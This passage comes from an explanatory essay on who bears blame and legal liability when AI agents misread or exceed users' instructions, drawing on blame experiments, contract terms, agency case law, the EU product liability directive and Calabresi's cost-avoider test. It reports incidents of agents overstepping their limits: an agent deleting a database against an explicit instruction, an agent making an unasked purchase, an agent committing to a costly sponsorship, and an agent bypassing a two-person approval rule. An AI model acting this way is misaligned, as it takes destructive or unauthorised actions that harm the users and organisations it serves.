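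It is uncertain how much less people blame the machine than the human. The journal version, by Awad and Levine (2020), reports five experiments. When both drivers erred, participants blamed the human about 17 points more than the machine in the first two experiments, but only about 3 points more in the last, which had 2,000 participants.

*Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, 2021) seems to have found the opposite. In experiments with 198 and 317 people, participants blamed automated cars more than human drivers for the same mistakes. But each participant judged only one kind of driver, and humans and machines never shared the controls, so no human driver could take some of the machine's blame.

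That explains only part of the difference. The earlier work also included cars with a single driver, either human or machine, and participants gave both scores of about 76 for failing to swerve. Franklin and colleagues considered several explanations for their own result but could not settle on one. One possibility was that people might hold machines to a higher standard, which fits their finding that participants who trusted automated cars more also blamed them more.

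Someone who is supposed to check an agent's work is in a similar position to the supervising driver. In Carro and Lagnado's first experiment, the user had made no obvious mistake, and people mostly blamed the AI. Once a critic points out that the user should have been watching, the story includes a mistake by the user as well as one by the agent. The car experiments suggest that people will then blame the agent less, even though it did nothing differently. Carro and Lagnado's unsupervised AI doesn't fit this idea well, because people didn't blame that user more, but in that story they could also blame the developer.

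The discount matters more because supervising drivers often cannot prevent the crash. In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022) point out that drivers have trouble taking over when the automation fails, and argue that it is unreasonable to expect them to stay so vigilant. People still hold them primarily responsible, as Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone would predict.

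Awad and Levine worry that juries will be too lenient with manufacturers for the same reason. They point out that before the 1960s people blamed car crashes on bad driving, so manufacturers had little reason to make cars that protected the people inside. It took national laws to change that. We don't know whether juries would be as lenient with the vendors of AI agents, since a user who delegates a task isn't at the controls like a driver and may never have agreed to watch the agent.

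### Blame as a clue

In the opinion article *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*, Killoran and Park (2026) argue that people's blame shouldn't be ignored, even if it shifts this easily. They agree that an AI system can't be morally responsible, and that blaming it can shield the people who designed and deployed it. But they think people's complaints contain information about what went wrong, and they sort these complaints into three kinds.

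Complaints of ignorance, such as "I don't know how it works", suggest that the system was too opaque. Complaints of diminished control, such as "I couldn't change what it decided", suggest that its designers took too much authority away from people. Condemnation, such as "it should never have been able to do that", suggests that the system broke a norm people care about, and a technical fix alone may not put that right.

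Some of the incidents fit these headings quite well. Geoffrey Fowler couldn't tell why Operator had bought his eggs, and Summer Yue couldn't stop OpenClaw from her phone. Replit's chief executive faulted his own product when he said that the deletion of Jason Lemkin's database should never have been possible.

Killoran and Park don't test their scheme, and the experiments give reason to be careful with it. Describing the AI in a story as two parts can cut the user's blame by almost half, so the amount of blame is a poor guide to who failed. The reasons people give are more useful. The juror who gave the AI system 65% of the fault for the lost data complained that it hadn't checked with anyone. Another juror, who had failed the comprehension check, blamed the vendor for not programming "guardrails" that would make it ask first. Both had noticed the missing approval request, though they disagreed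 about who was at fault.

The scheme also covers only complaints about AI, so it has no heading for complaints that the user should have written a better prompt, even though these might show that a product requires knowledge its users don't have.

### What the stories leave out

A vignette states as settled the facts that people argue about after a real incident. Nguyen and colleagues' jurors knew the restaurant owner's exact words and why the AI system deleted the files, whereas outsiders don't know what the users asked for in the Kiro and PocketOS cases. The jurors also read that the vendor could easily have added a request for consent. In a trial, experts for each side would argue about how easy that was and whether anyone would have read the request.

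Real jurors also hear evidence for days and have to agree on a verdict, whereas these participants judged alone and nobody had to pay. The participants were not typical jurors either, because Nguyen and colleagues admitted only people with a university degree and plenty of experience in online studies, and 94 of the 312 people who opened the survey dropped out.

The stories about car crashes, hacked accounts and damages claims all end in harm, so hindsight bias may have led participants to blame the user more. People who read the restaurant owner's request without learning the outcome might see nothing wrong with it.

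Some evidence suggests that reactions outside the laboratory are similar. Awad and colleagues point to a fatal crash in 2016 in which neither Tesla's Autopilot nor the driver braked for a truck. Press coverage focused on the driver, and a rumour spread that he had been watching a Harry Potter film, though investigation found no evidence of this. But the reaction to PocketOS seems quite different from Carro and Lagnado's results. Jer Crane hadn't asked for anything to be deleted, yet many programmers on Hacker News put all the blame on him.

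They may have been harsher because they were experienced users, like Banks's interviewees. They also had more to hold against him, including the exposed token and the missing backup, whereas the user in Carro and Lagnado's first story had only typed a request. None of the experiments varied the agent's permissions or whether it had asked for approval, which were the main points in the argument about Crane.

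## How law and contracts divide the loss

The mock jurors who judged the lost order records could divide the fault however they thought fair. Courts have less freedom because a user normally accepts the vendor's terms before an agent acts, and those terms leave most losses with the user.

### What the user agreed to

OpenAI's terms of use in early 2025, when Geoffrey Fowler tried Operator, required users to check output for accuracy before relying on it, with human review where appropriate. The terms excluded liability for indirect losses, including lost profits and lost data. They capped liability for other losses at the greater of $100 and what the user had paid for the service in the previous twelve months. Anthropic's consumer terms that year had a similar cap, based on six months of payments, but addressed agents more directly. They made users responsible for the actions Claude took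 on their input, and warned that those actions might contain errors or differ from what the user intended.

The duty to check output makes more sense for chatbots than for agents. A person can read a draft letter before sending it, but an order for eggs takes effect when the agent submits it, so the user can't review it first unless the agent stops and asks. A vendor that relied on this clause after an unwanted purchase would be blaming the user for not checking an order they had no chance to see.

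Vendors' advertising gives a different impression of the user's job than their terms do. When OpenAI launched Operator, it listed ordering groceries as a chore people could hand over. Cursor advertised guardrails against destructive commands, and OpenClaw's website promised to clear users' inboxes. The advertisements don't strictly contradict the terms, since a company can sell a useful tool without insuring its results. But a customer who sees the advertisement and skips the terms, as most people do, will expect to do much less checking than the contract requires.

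Banks have taken the same line. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan leaves losses caused by an AI agent with the client.

Liability caps matter less to consumers than they seem to. Operator came with a $200-a-month subscription, so OpenAI's cap was well above Fowler's $31.43 loss, and the cost of suing would have been the bigger obstacle. A cap hurts a firm that pays a few hundred dollars a month and loses its customer records. American courts usually enforce caps between businesses, though less readily if the vendor was grossly negligent. Caps don't bind people who never accepted the terms, such as the person who lost a place on a waitlist to someone else's agent.

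### Unclear instructions to a human agent

Courts dealt with misread instructions long before software existed. In law, an agent is a person who acts on behalf of someone else, called the principal, and under the principal's control. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, summarises the rules in its Restatements, which are not statutes but which American courts often follow.

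Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), an agent has authority to do something if the agent reasonably believes, from what the principal has communicated, that the principal wants it done. Open Casebook's online textbook *Agency* reproduces the test for whether that belief is reasonable. If the agent knows what the principal means by certain words, that meaning governs. Otherwise, the instructions mean what a reasonable person in the agent's position would take them to mean in context, given the agent's duty to the principal. The authority also covers steps necessary or incidental to the task. In the textbook's example, a driver hired to take a package across the country may buy fuel at the principal's expense, but not a games console.

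A principal who gives unclear instructions therefore bears the consequences of a reasonable misreading. In *Smith v. Union Savings & Loan Ass'n* (Supreme Court of Colorado, 1935), a Wyoming lender sent its Colorado agent, B. T. Smith, a cheque for $551.60 to clear taxes on a borrower's property. The covering letter indicated that this should pay the city improvement taxes in full, as well as some overdue taxes. Smith paid the overdue taxes but only the current instalments of the improvement taxes. The borrower later defaulted, and the lender sued Smith for $427.62.

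The court found that the lender's letters were inconsistent and that the cheque could not have covered everything they seemed to demand. Paying future instalments early would also have been unusual in Colorado. Smith had written to the lender more than once to explain how he understood the job, and nobody had corrected him. The court held that his reading was reasonable and that the lender had to bear the loss.

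The Arizona Court of Appeals reached the opposite conclusion in *Gardenhire v. Phoenix Title and Trust Co* (1970). William Gardenhire had sold some land, and told the company that handled the payments to pass his share of each $200 monthly instalment to his former wife, to support their three children. In 1963 the buyers paid off the remaining $9,749.31 all at once, and the company sent her that money too. A year later Gardenhire discovered that the children were in foster care. He tried to cancel the payments, but none remained. The court held that the lump sum had made his instructions ambiguous, and that the company had "a duty to call its principal for clarification". It relied on an older Restatement, under which an agent who should realise that instructions have conflicting interpretations ordinarily has no authority to act on them before asking.

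The two cases are compatible. Smith told his principal how he read the instructions and gave it a chance to object. Gardenhire's company faced a situation his instructions didn't cover and carried on as if they did. The agent at PocketOS did much the same when it ran into a credential problem. Fowler's prompt was good enough by this standard, because a human assistant would know the difference between finding eggs and buying them.

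None of this would matter to the shop. Under the rule of apparent authority, an agent's actions bind the principal if an outsider reasonably believes that the agent has authority and something the principal did led to that belief. Instacart received an order from Fowler's account, with his saved card, and had no way to know what he had typed to Operator.

A principal who has to honour such a deal can claim the money back from a human agent who exceeded the instructions. An AI system can't pay, so the duty to ask would help a user only if a court held the vendor liable for a breach. Neither Restatement rule settles whether the vendor would be liable.

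### When the agent is a tool

American law already had a category for software that makes contracts. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999) is a model law that every state except New York has enacted, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. It defines an "electronic agent" as a program that someone uses to initiate an action or respond to electronic messages without a person reviewing each step. Under the Act, two such programs can form a contract even if no person knew the terms.

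The official comments describe an electronic agent as a tool, and the person who employs a tool is generally responsible for its results. This rule worked well for online bookshops in 1999, which could not refuse to honour a sale merely because no employee had seen the order. The rule is harsher on a shopper who uses an AI agent, because the shopper is bound by the agent's actions, as a principal would be, but cannot bring a claim against the agent for carelessness. The commissioners foresaw that programs might one day learn from experience and act autonomously, and wrote that courts could then interpret the definition of an electronic agent accordingly.

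The model law also lets customers undo some mistakes. Suppose a customer means to order 10 books from a website but types 100 and has no chance to correct it. The customer can cancel if they promptly tell the seller about the error, follow reasonable instructions for returning the books, and have not used or benefited from them. The seller can't remove this right by contract.

But the right protects only individuals, and only from their own errors in dealing with someone else's electronic agent. An error by the software falls under any agreed error-checking procedure or the ordinary law of mistake. The customer also loses the right if the seller's system gave them a chance to prevent or correct the error, for instance with a confirmation screen. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws wanted to encourage such screens and presumably expected people to read them, but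 Anthropic's testers often didn't.

Fowler could hardly use this rule. He made no typing error, and the program that ordered the eggs was acting for him, not for Instacart. If Instacart displayed a checkout page, only Operator received it. A court would have to decide whether showing a confirmation screen to a customer's software gives the customer an opportunity to correct an error, a situation the commissioners had no reason to consider.

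The rule fits better when a company uses its own agent to deal with customers. A Canadian case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), concerned such an arrangement, though the software was a chatbot that only gave information. It told Jake Moffatt that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling, but the policy on another page of the airline's website didn't allow this. The airline argued that he could have found the correct policy on that page. It also suggested, as the tribunal understood it, that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected both arguments. It saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of a company's website against another, and it awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages.

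Air Canada's first argument was a version of the complaint that the user failed to supervise the agent. The tribunal rejected it, even though Moffatt could have checked the chatbot's answer in a few minutes. The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions don't bind other courts. Unlike users of Claude and ChatGPT, Moffatt hadn't accepted a duty to verify the chatbot's answers. Amazon and Railway blamed the user in public statements, where, unlike Air Canada, they didn't have to produce evidence.

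### Defective software in the European Union

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) gives some people a claim that a vendor's terms can't remove. It makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products without proof of carelessness, and it treats software as a product, including AI systems that run in the cloud. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. An older agent could also be covered if an update substantially changes its risks, as replacing the underlying model might.

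A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. An agent that writes poor slides is not defective in this sense. Courts must consider the product's foreseeable use, which under the directive's preamble includes misuse that is "not unreasonable under the circumstances", such as a machine user's lapse of concentration. Warnings alone can't make an unsafe product safe. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for harm that behaviour causes.

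These principles weaken each of the usual complaints against the user. A vendor could not defend a dangerous agent simply by pointing to a warning in the manual that rule files are unreliable. It would also find it harder to blame the user for poor supervision, because vendors can foresee that people will stop reading approval requests. Anthropic has measured how often this happens, so its own research could help a claimant.

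A court may still reduce or refuse compensation if the injured person's own negligence contributed to the damage. The directive's preamble gives the example of someone who fails to install an update that would have prevented the damage. A vendor could argue that approving a deletion without reading it was just as careless. The claimant would reply that the lapse was foreseeable and the product should have allowed for it. The directive doesn't say when a lapse of concentration becomes negligence, so judges will have to decide how much weight to give the user's approval as evidence.

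The law also helps claimants prove their case. A court can order a manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence and can presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant may need to show only that a defect was likely, without explaining how the AI system works. Access to the vendor's logs could be the most valuable part of the law for a user whose only evidence is an agent's apology.

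The company whose name is on the product is liable as a manufacturer even if somebody else built it. If a defective model causes the harm, the model's developer is liable too, and the injured person can recover the full amount from either the developer or the agent's vendor. Free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity is exempt. This exemption may protect volunteers who give away an agent like OpenClaw, but not a company that builds the same code into a paid product.

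The directive's main weakness is the list of losses it covers. Only natural persons can claim, which excludes companies, and they can claim only for death or injury, damage to property and the loss of data. The directive excludes data that people use for professional purposes, even if they also use it privately.

| What the agent does | Can the owner claim under the directive? |
|---|---|
| Deletes a family's only copies of its photos | Yes, if the agent was defective |
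| Deletes photos that the family can restore free of charge | Probably not, because there may be no material loss |
| Deletes a photo library that its owner also uses for work | No |
| Ruins a laptop that its owner uses both privately and for work | Yes, if the agent was defective |
| Deletes a company's customer database | No |
| Buys something the user didn't want | No, because the loss is purely financial |

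It looks odd to treat the laptop and the photo library differently. The European Union excluded mixed-use data to avoid an excessive number of lawsuits. Most of the coding-agent incidents that have made the news fall under this exclusion. A business that loses its data has to rely on its contracts or on national law, both of which the directive leaves in place.

### When the user is sued for carelessness

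Outsiders harmed by an agent may also sue the person who was using it. They usually claim negligence, which depends largely on the tests of reasonable care and foreseeable harm that the mock jurors applied.

Andrew Selbst, a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, argued in "Negligence and AI's Human Users" (2020) that AI fits this test badly. He was writing mainly about people who use AI to help make decisions, such as doctors. A doctor may be unable to tell which of a system's recommendations are wrong, and can't stay vigilant constantly. If courts find that such users behaved reasonably, they won't be liable, and the victims may get nothing.

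The moral crumple zone describes cases where the user takes too much of the blame, and Selbst has the opposite concern. Both concerns could be right about different cases, because a jury that knows the outcome may be too harsh on a user, and a judge who takes the user's limits seriously may find that no one was careless.

The argument about foreseeability is weaker for agents than for medical advice. Liability for negligence generally depends on whether a person could foresee the kind of harm, not exactly how it would happen. The restaurant owner in the mock jurors' story could not have known which files the AI system would delete. But he knew that his neighbour's records were on the server, and after the publicity about Replit and PocketOS, a court might well find that he should have foreseen a deletion. Each widely reported accident makes the next user's ignorance harder to excuse, even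 if users don't change their habits.

Users also can't rely entirely on the defence that everyone does the same. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American appeals court considered two tugboats that had lost their barges in a storm. Neither tug had a working radio that could have received the weather warnings, and most tug owners didn't supply one. The court held the owner responsible anyway, because a whole industry can be slow to adopt a sensible precaution. Johnston's substitution test would probably have excused the captains, but the court could still hold the owner liable because it was deciding who should pay for the barges. By the same reasoning, a company that lets its agents run without permission checks would get limited help from showing that many others do the same.

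### Colorado, Congress and a European dispute

New legislation about AI and fault covers less of this subject than headlines suggest. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) replaces the state's earlier AI law. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), the governor signed the bill on 14 May, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by x.AI delays it.

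The law applies to technology that materially influences "consequential decisions" about people, in areas such as jobs, housing, loans, insurance and health care, so it doesn't cover a coding agent that deletes a database. Its rule on dividing fault covers only claims of unlawful discrimination. In those claims, a court divides responsibility between the developer and the deployer, the business that used the system, according to how much each was at fault.

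The wording of a prompt could affect who is held liable. Suppose an employer tells an agent to shortlist applicants who would "fit in with a young team", and the agent rejects older people. That instruction would be strong evidence against the employer. If the employer had asked only for the best-qualified applicants, the developer would have more to explain. The developer is liable only if the employer used the system in a way the developer intended, advertised, configured or agreed to, so advertising it broadly increases the developer's risk of liability. The law also voids contract terms that make one party cover liability for the other's part in the discrimination. A vendor therefore can't promise a fair hiring tool and then use its contract to make the employer pay the whole cost of the tool's failures.

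The law gives victims no new right to sue, so they must rely on existing anti-discrimination law. The state's attorney general enforces the new duties on disclosure and review.

A discussion draft in Congress, the SAFE AI Act, would go well beyond discrimination. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) reports that it would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. That would help the person removed from the waitlist, who had no contract with anyone and had not written the prompt. It would help less when users harm only themselves, as Fowler did. Much would also depend on whose intention counts, because a deletion the developer never intended might be a fair reading of what the user wrote.

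The European Union planned a separate law for fault-based claims, the AI Liability Directive, but the European Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, about the gaps this left and the difficulty of assigning responsibility among the companies involved in an AI product. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that Parliament is divided over bringing such rules back. One Green member, comparing AI to a phone charger, said "we never call it innovative" if the charger explodes in someone's house.

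### PocketOS and Fowler

PocketOS got its data back. If it hadn't, any claim for the loss would have depended first on its contracts with Cursor and Railway. If those contracts capped liability the way OpenAI's do, PocketOS might have recovered little more than its subscription fees. It could have argued that Cursor's advertised guardrails were a promise that Cursor broke. Cursor would have replied that PocketOS left a powerful token in a readable file, and Railway would have said that its documentation disclosed what would happen to the backups.

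PocketOS reached Anthropic's model through Cursor, so it may have had no contract with Anthropic for this work and no contractual cap on damages. But in negligence cases, American courts are reluctant to compensate purely financial losses between parties without a contract, and they have disagreed about whether data counts as property. The new European directive would not have helped, because PocketOS is a company and the data was used for professional purposes.

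Jer Crane also had obligations to his customers. The car rental businesses had contracts with PocketOS, not with Cursor, Railway or Anthropic, so their claims would have gone to PocketOS first. PocketOS could not have defended itself by blaming the agent, any more than Air Canada could by blaming its chatbot. PocketOS would then have had to recover the money from vendors whose terms may have limited what they owed, so the loss would have tended to stay with Crane.

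Fowler's position was simpler but not much better. The contract with Instacart probably bound him. The law of mistake helps mainly when the other side knew about or caused the error, or when enforcing the deal would be grossly unfair. A court would be unlikely to consider the price of the eggs grossly unfair. He had a stronger argument against OpenAI, which had admitted that Operator should have asked him first. But few people would sue over $31.43, and a refund would have depended on OpenAI's or Instacart's goodwill.

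A European shopper with the same complaint next year would have no claim under the directive, because an unwanted purchase is a purely financial loss. If the same agent had deleted the shopper's only wedding photos, the vendor could be liable regardless of its terms.

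## Who should answer for misread intent

Contracts make users bear most losses from an agent's mistakes, but vendors write those contracts, so the terms don't settle who ought to answer for the mistakes. That question is hardest when an agent misreads what someone wanted and nobody was obviously reckless.

*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) discusses a case of this kind that The New York Times reported in March 2026. Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot at the World Economic Forum in Davos, or at least some meetings there. While he slept, the agent negotiated with a Swiss businessman and agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. Heyneman said he couldn't pay, and the organisers threatened to bar him from the event. He eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

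### The user, the employer and the vendor

The case against Heyneman is that the vendor had no way of knowing he couldn't afford $31,000, and he could have typed a spending limit in a few seconds. He also chose to delegate a negotiation and go to bed. In *Governing AI Agents*, Noam Kolt (2025) quotes the legal scholars Ayres and Balkin, who hold that nobody should owe a lower duty of care because they used an AI agent instead of a human one.

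Some engineers are just as strict with themselves. *Humans are responsible for their AI tools* (2026), a blog post from the prompt engineering software company PromptLayer, compares a coding agent to an intern who drops a database table. One of the company's own engineers had lost a table to a coding agent. PromptLayer holds whoever set up the environment, provided the access and approved the action responsible. The comparison is kinder to users than it sounds, because colleagues tend to ask who gave the intern the password, and in many companies setup, access and approval are three different people's jobs.

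Huang draws a further argument from a Google DeepMind proposal on delegation. If nobody can formally specify the expected outcome, the instruction grants a licence rather than defining a task. On this view, Heyneman licensed the agent to get him into Davos somehow, and people who grant licences accept the risk. But Huang adds that most open-ended use of agents would count as licensing. Vendors sell agents for that use, so the argument can't be held against users alone.

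When the user is an employee, the organisation that deployed the agent usually chose what it could access. Wang and colleagues report that in the Kiro outage, the agent inherited the engineer's permissions and place in Amazon's approval process, which let it bypass the two-person rule. Organisations also set the deadlines and adoption targets. Huang reports that only 28% of organisations can reliably connect an agent's actions to a human "sponsor". In their defence, organisations can use only the controls that vendors offer, and they can't prevent every employee from leaving a secret in a file.

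The vendor decides what an agent does when its instructions don't cover a situation, including whether it must ask before spending money. The vendor can also see a failure recur across thousands of customers, most of whom will encounter it only once. An article in Lawfare argues that developers are generally best placed to correct safety problems, through their choices about training, model design and safeguards. Vendors also advertise agents as able to take over whole chores, which encourages the delegation that critics blame users for.

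A vendor's best defense is that it can't know what users intend but don't say. An agent that asked about everything would be useless, and if the vendor paid for every misreading, it would have to charge careful customers for harm caused by other people's careless prompts.

### Control and knowledge

All of these arguments are partly right, so choosing between them requires a standard. The most familiar one is control. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias uses a candle to explain how this standard applies to ordinary machines. Someone who uses a candle properly and still burns the house down is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. People learn what an object will do from a manual, or from common knowledge in the case of candles, and anyone who then uses it accepts the consequences.

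People haven't agreed on what an AI agent should be expected to do when someone asks it for a speaking slot, so they can argue indefinitely about whether the sponsorship was expected behavior or a defect.

Yao argues that when a user sets a goal and an agent designs the steps, the user controls the "what" and the agent controls the "how". Heyneman asked for access to Davos, and the agent chose to get it by sponsorship. Yao thinks the crucial question is whether the agent ever proposed that route to him. It evidently didn't, so he had not accepted any plan that included the commitment, and it was mainly the vendor that had the power to require such a check. The European think tank interface finds a precedent in laws on automated vehicles, which shift responsibility from drivers to manufacturers as cars become more autonomous.

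Control also includes the ability to intervene. *Operational Agency* (2026), a legal paper on tracing fault in AI systems, considers agents that start other agents out of the user's sight. If the developer's design prevented the user from observing those agents, the user's failure to intervene was a foreseeable result of that design and shouldn't excuse the developer. This argument doesn't apply to a user who could have watched the agents but didn't.

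Knowledge of the risk is harder to assign because each party knows something different. Users know their own budgets and which of their photographs have no copy. Vendors know, or could find out, how often their agents go wrong, but may not disclose it. Huang cites the MIT AI Agent Index, a survey of 30 leading agents, 25 of which had no disclosed internal safety evaluations. The risks that users can reasonably claim not to have known about are also changing. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) notes that users often can't foresee an agent's decisions, but predicts that negligence by users will become more relevant as the dangers become common knowledge.

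### The cheapest cost avoider

A third standard asks who could have prevented the harm most cheaply. American courts already had a rule of roughly this kind for negligence, which the judge Learned Hand put into a formula in 1947. A person is negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of a precaution, P is the probability of the accident and L is the loss it would cause. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi thought this asked too much of courts. In a 1970 book he proposed looking for the "cheapest cost avoider", and he defined that party by a thought experiment. Suppose the loss falls on someone arbitrarily, and that person can bribe anybody to behave differently. The cheapest cost avoider is the party most worth bribing.

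Calabresi and Hirschoff (1972), in *Hacia un test para determinar la responsabilidad objetiva*, the Spanish version of an article on liability without fault, propose a test for who should pay for an accident. The court decides only which party was better placed to weigh the cost of the accident against the cost of avoiding it, and to act on the answer. That party pays, whether or not it behaved unreasonably. The court doesn't decide whether anyone should have taken the precaution.

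They use a small example to show why it matters who pays. An injurer can prevent a $100 accident for $5, and the victim can prevent it for $50. If the law gives nothing to careless victims, the injurer can skip the $5 precaution, knowing that the victim must either spend $50 or bear the loss. If the victim prevents the accident, it costs $45 more than necessary. A vendor whose terms leave losses with its customers is in much the same position as the injurer.

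An invented example shows how the costs might compare for agents. Suppose people run a million shopping tasks, and one in a thousand ends in an unwanted $30 purchase. The total loss is $30,000, or three cents a task. If a user watches the screen for two minutes to avoid that risk, and values the time at $15 an hour, watching costs 50 cents a task, or $500,000 across all the tasks. If the vendor can add a reliable confirmation step for $20,000, it should, and the users were right not to watch. *Principles for product liability with application to AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, makes the general point that a maker pays once for a central design change, which saves every user from having to be constantly careful.

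The result depends on the figures. Added confirmations also take up users' time, and approval fatigue makes them less reliable. The result also changes when one customer has far more to lose than the others. PocketOS knew that its customers couldn't trade without its data, so an off-site copy was worth much more to PocketOS than to someone hosting a hobby project. Railway couldn't easily tell the two kinds of customer apart.

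#### What a warning changes

Vendors usually say they warned the user. Calabresi and Hirschoff consider a product that, very rarely, causes its user to lose a leg. Even a clear warning doesn't let customers weigh the risk sensibly, because they can't tell whether they are among the few who will be harmed. The manufacturer can look for a safer product or for a test that identifies the people at risk. If it sells such a test with the product, the customer may become the better judge, but only if there is a reasonable alternative to the product. Someone can switch to another cosmetic, but a patient who needs the only drug for a fatal disease can't act on the warning.

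A notice that an agent "may misinterpret instructions" resembles the bare warning, because users can't tell from it which of their prompts the agent will misread. A preview of what the agent is about to do is more like the test. Someone who reads an accurate preview of the sponsorship and approves it has little reason to complain. An employee whose manager insists that they use the agent is closer to the patient.

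A manufacturer also can't escape responsibility simply by forbidding a use. Calabresi and Hirschoff point out that people will mow where there are stones whatever the label says, so a warning against it shouldn't protect the mower's maker when a stone hits a passer-by. For very unusual uses, though, the user is the better judge. Giving a coding agent access to a live system is too common for a vendor to call unexpected.

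Segal (2026), in *The Cheapest Cost Avoider is Dead*, argues that Calabresi's test goes wrong with AI because courts apply it to the most visible person. A doctor, driver or loan officer at the scene often looks like the cheapest cost avoider but has no meaningful control over the risks built into the system. Segal would place liability on whoever can best observe and govern those risks at scale. This seems to be a caution about applying the test rather than a refutation of it, since a person with no control over a risk isn't the cheapest cost avoider.

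### Who gains from the agent

The last standard holds that those who profit from an activity should bear its costs. Nguyen and colleagues cite a 1944 California case in which Justice Traynor argued that a manufacturer can insure against injuries and distribute the cost among the public. Pardolesi and Tassone explain in *Guido Calabresi on Torts* that each buyer pays a slightly higher price and is in effect insured. According to *Agents of Chaos* (2026), some legal scholars go further and would let courts make developers give up profits that they earned unjustly at other people's expense.

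This standard settles little between a vendor and its customer, because both gain: the vendor collects fees and the customer saves time. It is more useful in a workplace, where the employer gets most of the benefit and the employee may get only a tighter deadline. It is most useful when the victim is an outsider. The gym member who lost a place on a waitlist to someone else's agent gained nothing from the agent's work, and it is hard to see why they should bear any of the loss.

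### The responsibility gap

Matthias doubted that anyone could fairly answer for some machines. He imagined a lift that learns from the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. The missed meeting costs a lot of money. The manufacturer can say that the lift had changed its own settings since installation, and nobody in the building told it to ignore that floor. Matthias argued that responsibility requires control, and that neither the manufacturer nor the operator had enough of it to be justly held responsible. Since society won't give up such machines, it faces what he called a "responsibility gap".

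The argument doesn't fully fit today's agents. Matthias wrote about machines that keep learning as they work, whereas the model behind an agent generally stays the same while a customer uses it, even though the agent's memory and instructions change. His main premise still holds, because no vendor can predict each action and the same prompt can lead to different ones.

Critics reply that people made choices before every one of those actions. Somebody decided to sell the agent, to connect it to a payment card and to let it proceed without asking. OpenAI couldn't have known that Operator would buy Geoffrey Fowler's eggs, but it had measured how often Operator failed to ask for confirmation and released it anyway. Matthias dismisses this kind of statistical knowledge because a low error rate doesn't guarantee that a particular lift will work properly. That is true, but a company can still answer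 for releasing a product with a known failure rate, as it would for selling brakes that fail one time in a thousand.

Accepting the gap also raises a practical worry. Kolt observes that designers and operators could point to an agent's autonomy to absolve themselves, and that operators might even avoid liability by failing to control their agents. California's AB 316 partly prevents this. Yao notes that under the law, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't rely on the system's autonomy as a standalone defence.

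The reply shows that somebody is answerable, but not who. Yao grants that misbehaviour by agents is foreseeable in general, and that this may establish a duty to take care. But that doesn't settle how to divide the fault between a user who gave a loose instruction, an employer who granted wide access and a vendor whose agent didn't ask for clarification. Matthias also deliberately treats moral responsibility and legal liability as one. Separating them closes part of the responsibility gap, because a company can owe compensation for an accident that was nobody's fault.

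### Four kinds of instruction

The table applies the four standards to an instruction that doesn't mention the harmful action, an ambiguous instruction, an instruction the agent disobeyed, and broad access granted by someone who understood what they were granting.

| What happened | Control over the cause | Knowledge of the risk | Cheapest prevention | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent: Fowler asks for the price of eggs and Operator buys some | Vendor | Vendor | Vendor, by enforcing approval for purchases | User and vendor |
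| Ambiguous: a user asks an agent to "clear" notifications and it deletes them | User and vendor | User knows the meaning; vendor knows that people write this way | Vendor, by making the agent ask | User and vendor |
| Explicit but broken: Jason Lemkin forbids changes and Replit's agent deletes his database | Vendor | Vendor, and increasingly users | Whoever can lock the data; here, the vendor | User and vendor |
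| Broad access: a company knowingly lets an agent run unchecked on a live system | Deploying organisation | Deploying organisation | Usually the deploying organisation, by narrowing the access | Mostly the deploying organisation |

The entries are judgements, and different facts can change them. For example, PocketOS doesn't belong in the bottom row, because Jer Crane says he didn't know what his token allowed.

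Even so, the standards conflict in several places. An instruction may omit something that only the user could know, as Heyneman's omitted his budget. The user's knowledge then counts against the user, but how easily the mistake could have been avoided still counts against the vendor, whose agent could have learned the limit by asking one question.

The conflict is sharper when an agent breaks an explicit instruction. Alexey Grigorev had told Claude Code not to touch production, and whether it obeyed was up to the model. By the standard of control, he had done his part. But if responsibility depends on who could have prevented the loss most easily, he was at least as well placed as Anthropic, because he could have turned on deletion protection in minutes. Lemkin's case is different because Replit ran the whole platform.

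Granting an agent broad access seems to count heavily against an organisation, but other parties may also have been able to stop the damage. A host that delays every deletion, for example, protects all its customers at once, including the reckless ones. Calabresi and Hirschoff recognise that the party best placed to judge a risk may not be best placed to act on it. In that case they would compare the parties' advantages, which is sensible but makes their test much less simple.

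A reasonable way to resolve most of these conflicts is to assign blame according to control and knowledge, and to decide who pays according to cost and benefit. Under this approach, Heyneman deserves little blame because he didn't choose the sponsorship and had little reason to expect it. The vendor should probably carry most of the loss, even if its engineers were careful. Grigorev deserves some blame because he saw the destructive command and let it run, and he could fairly bear a good part of the cost.

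This division can make a user pay for a loss merely because a precaution was cheap, even if the user didn't know the precaution existed. Calabresi didn't treat efficiency as decisive. Pardolesi and Tassone stress that he wanted courts to consider welfare together with justice and fairness.

### How users differ from pilots

Human-factors research gives good reasons to look beyond the person nearest the accident, but the people it studied were in a different position from someone typing a prompt.

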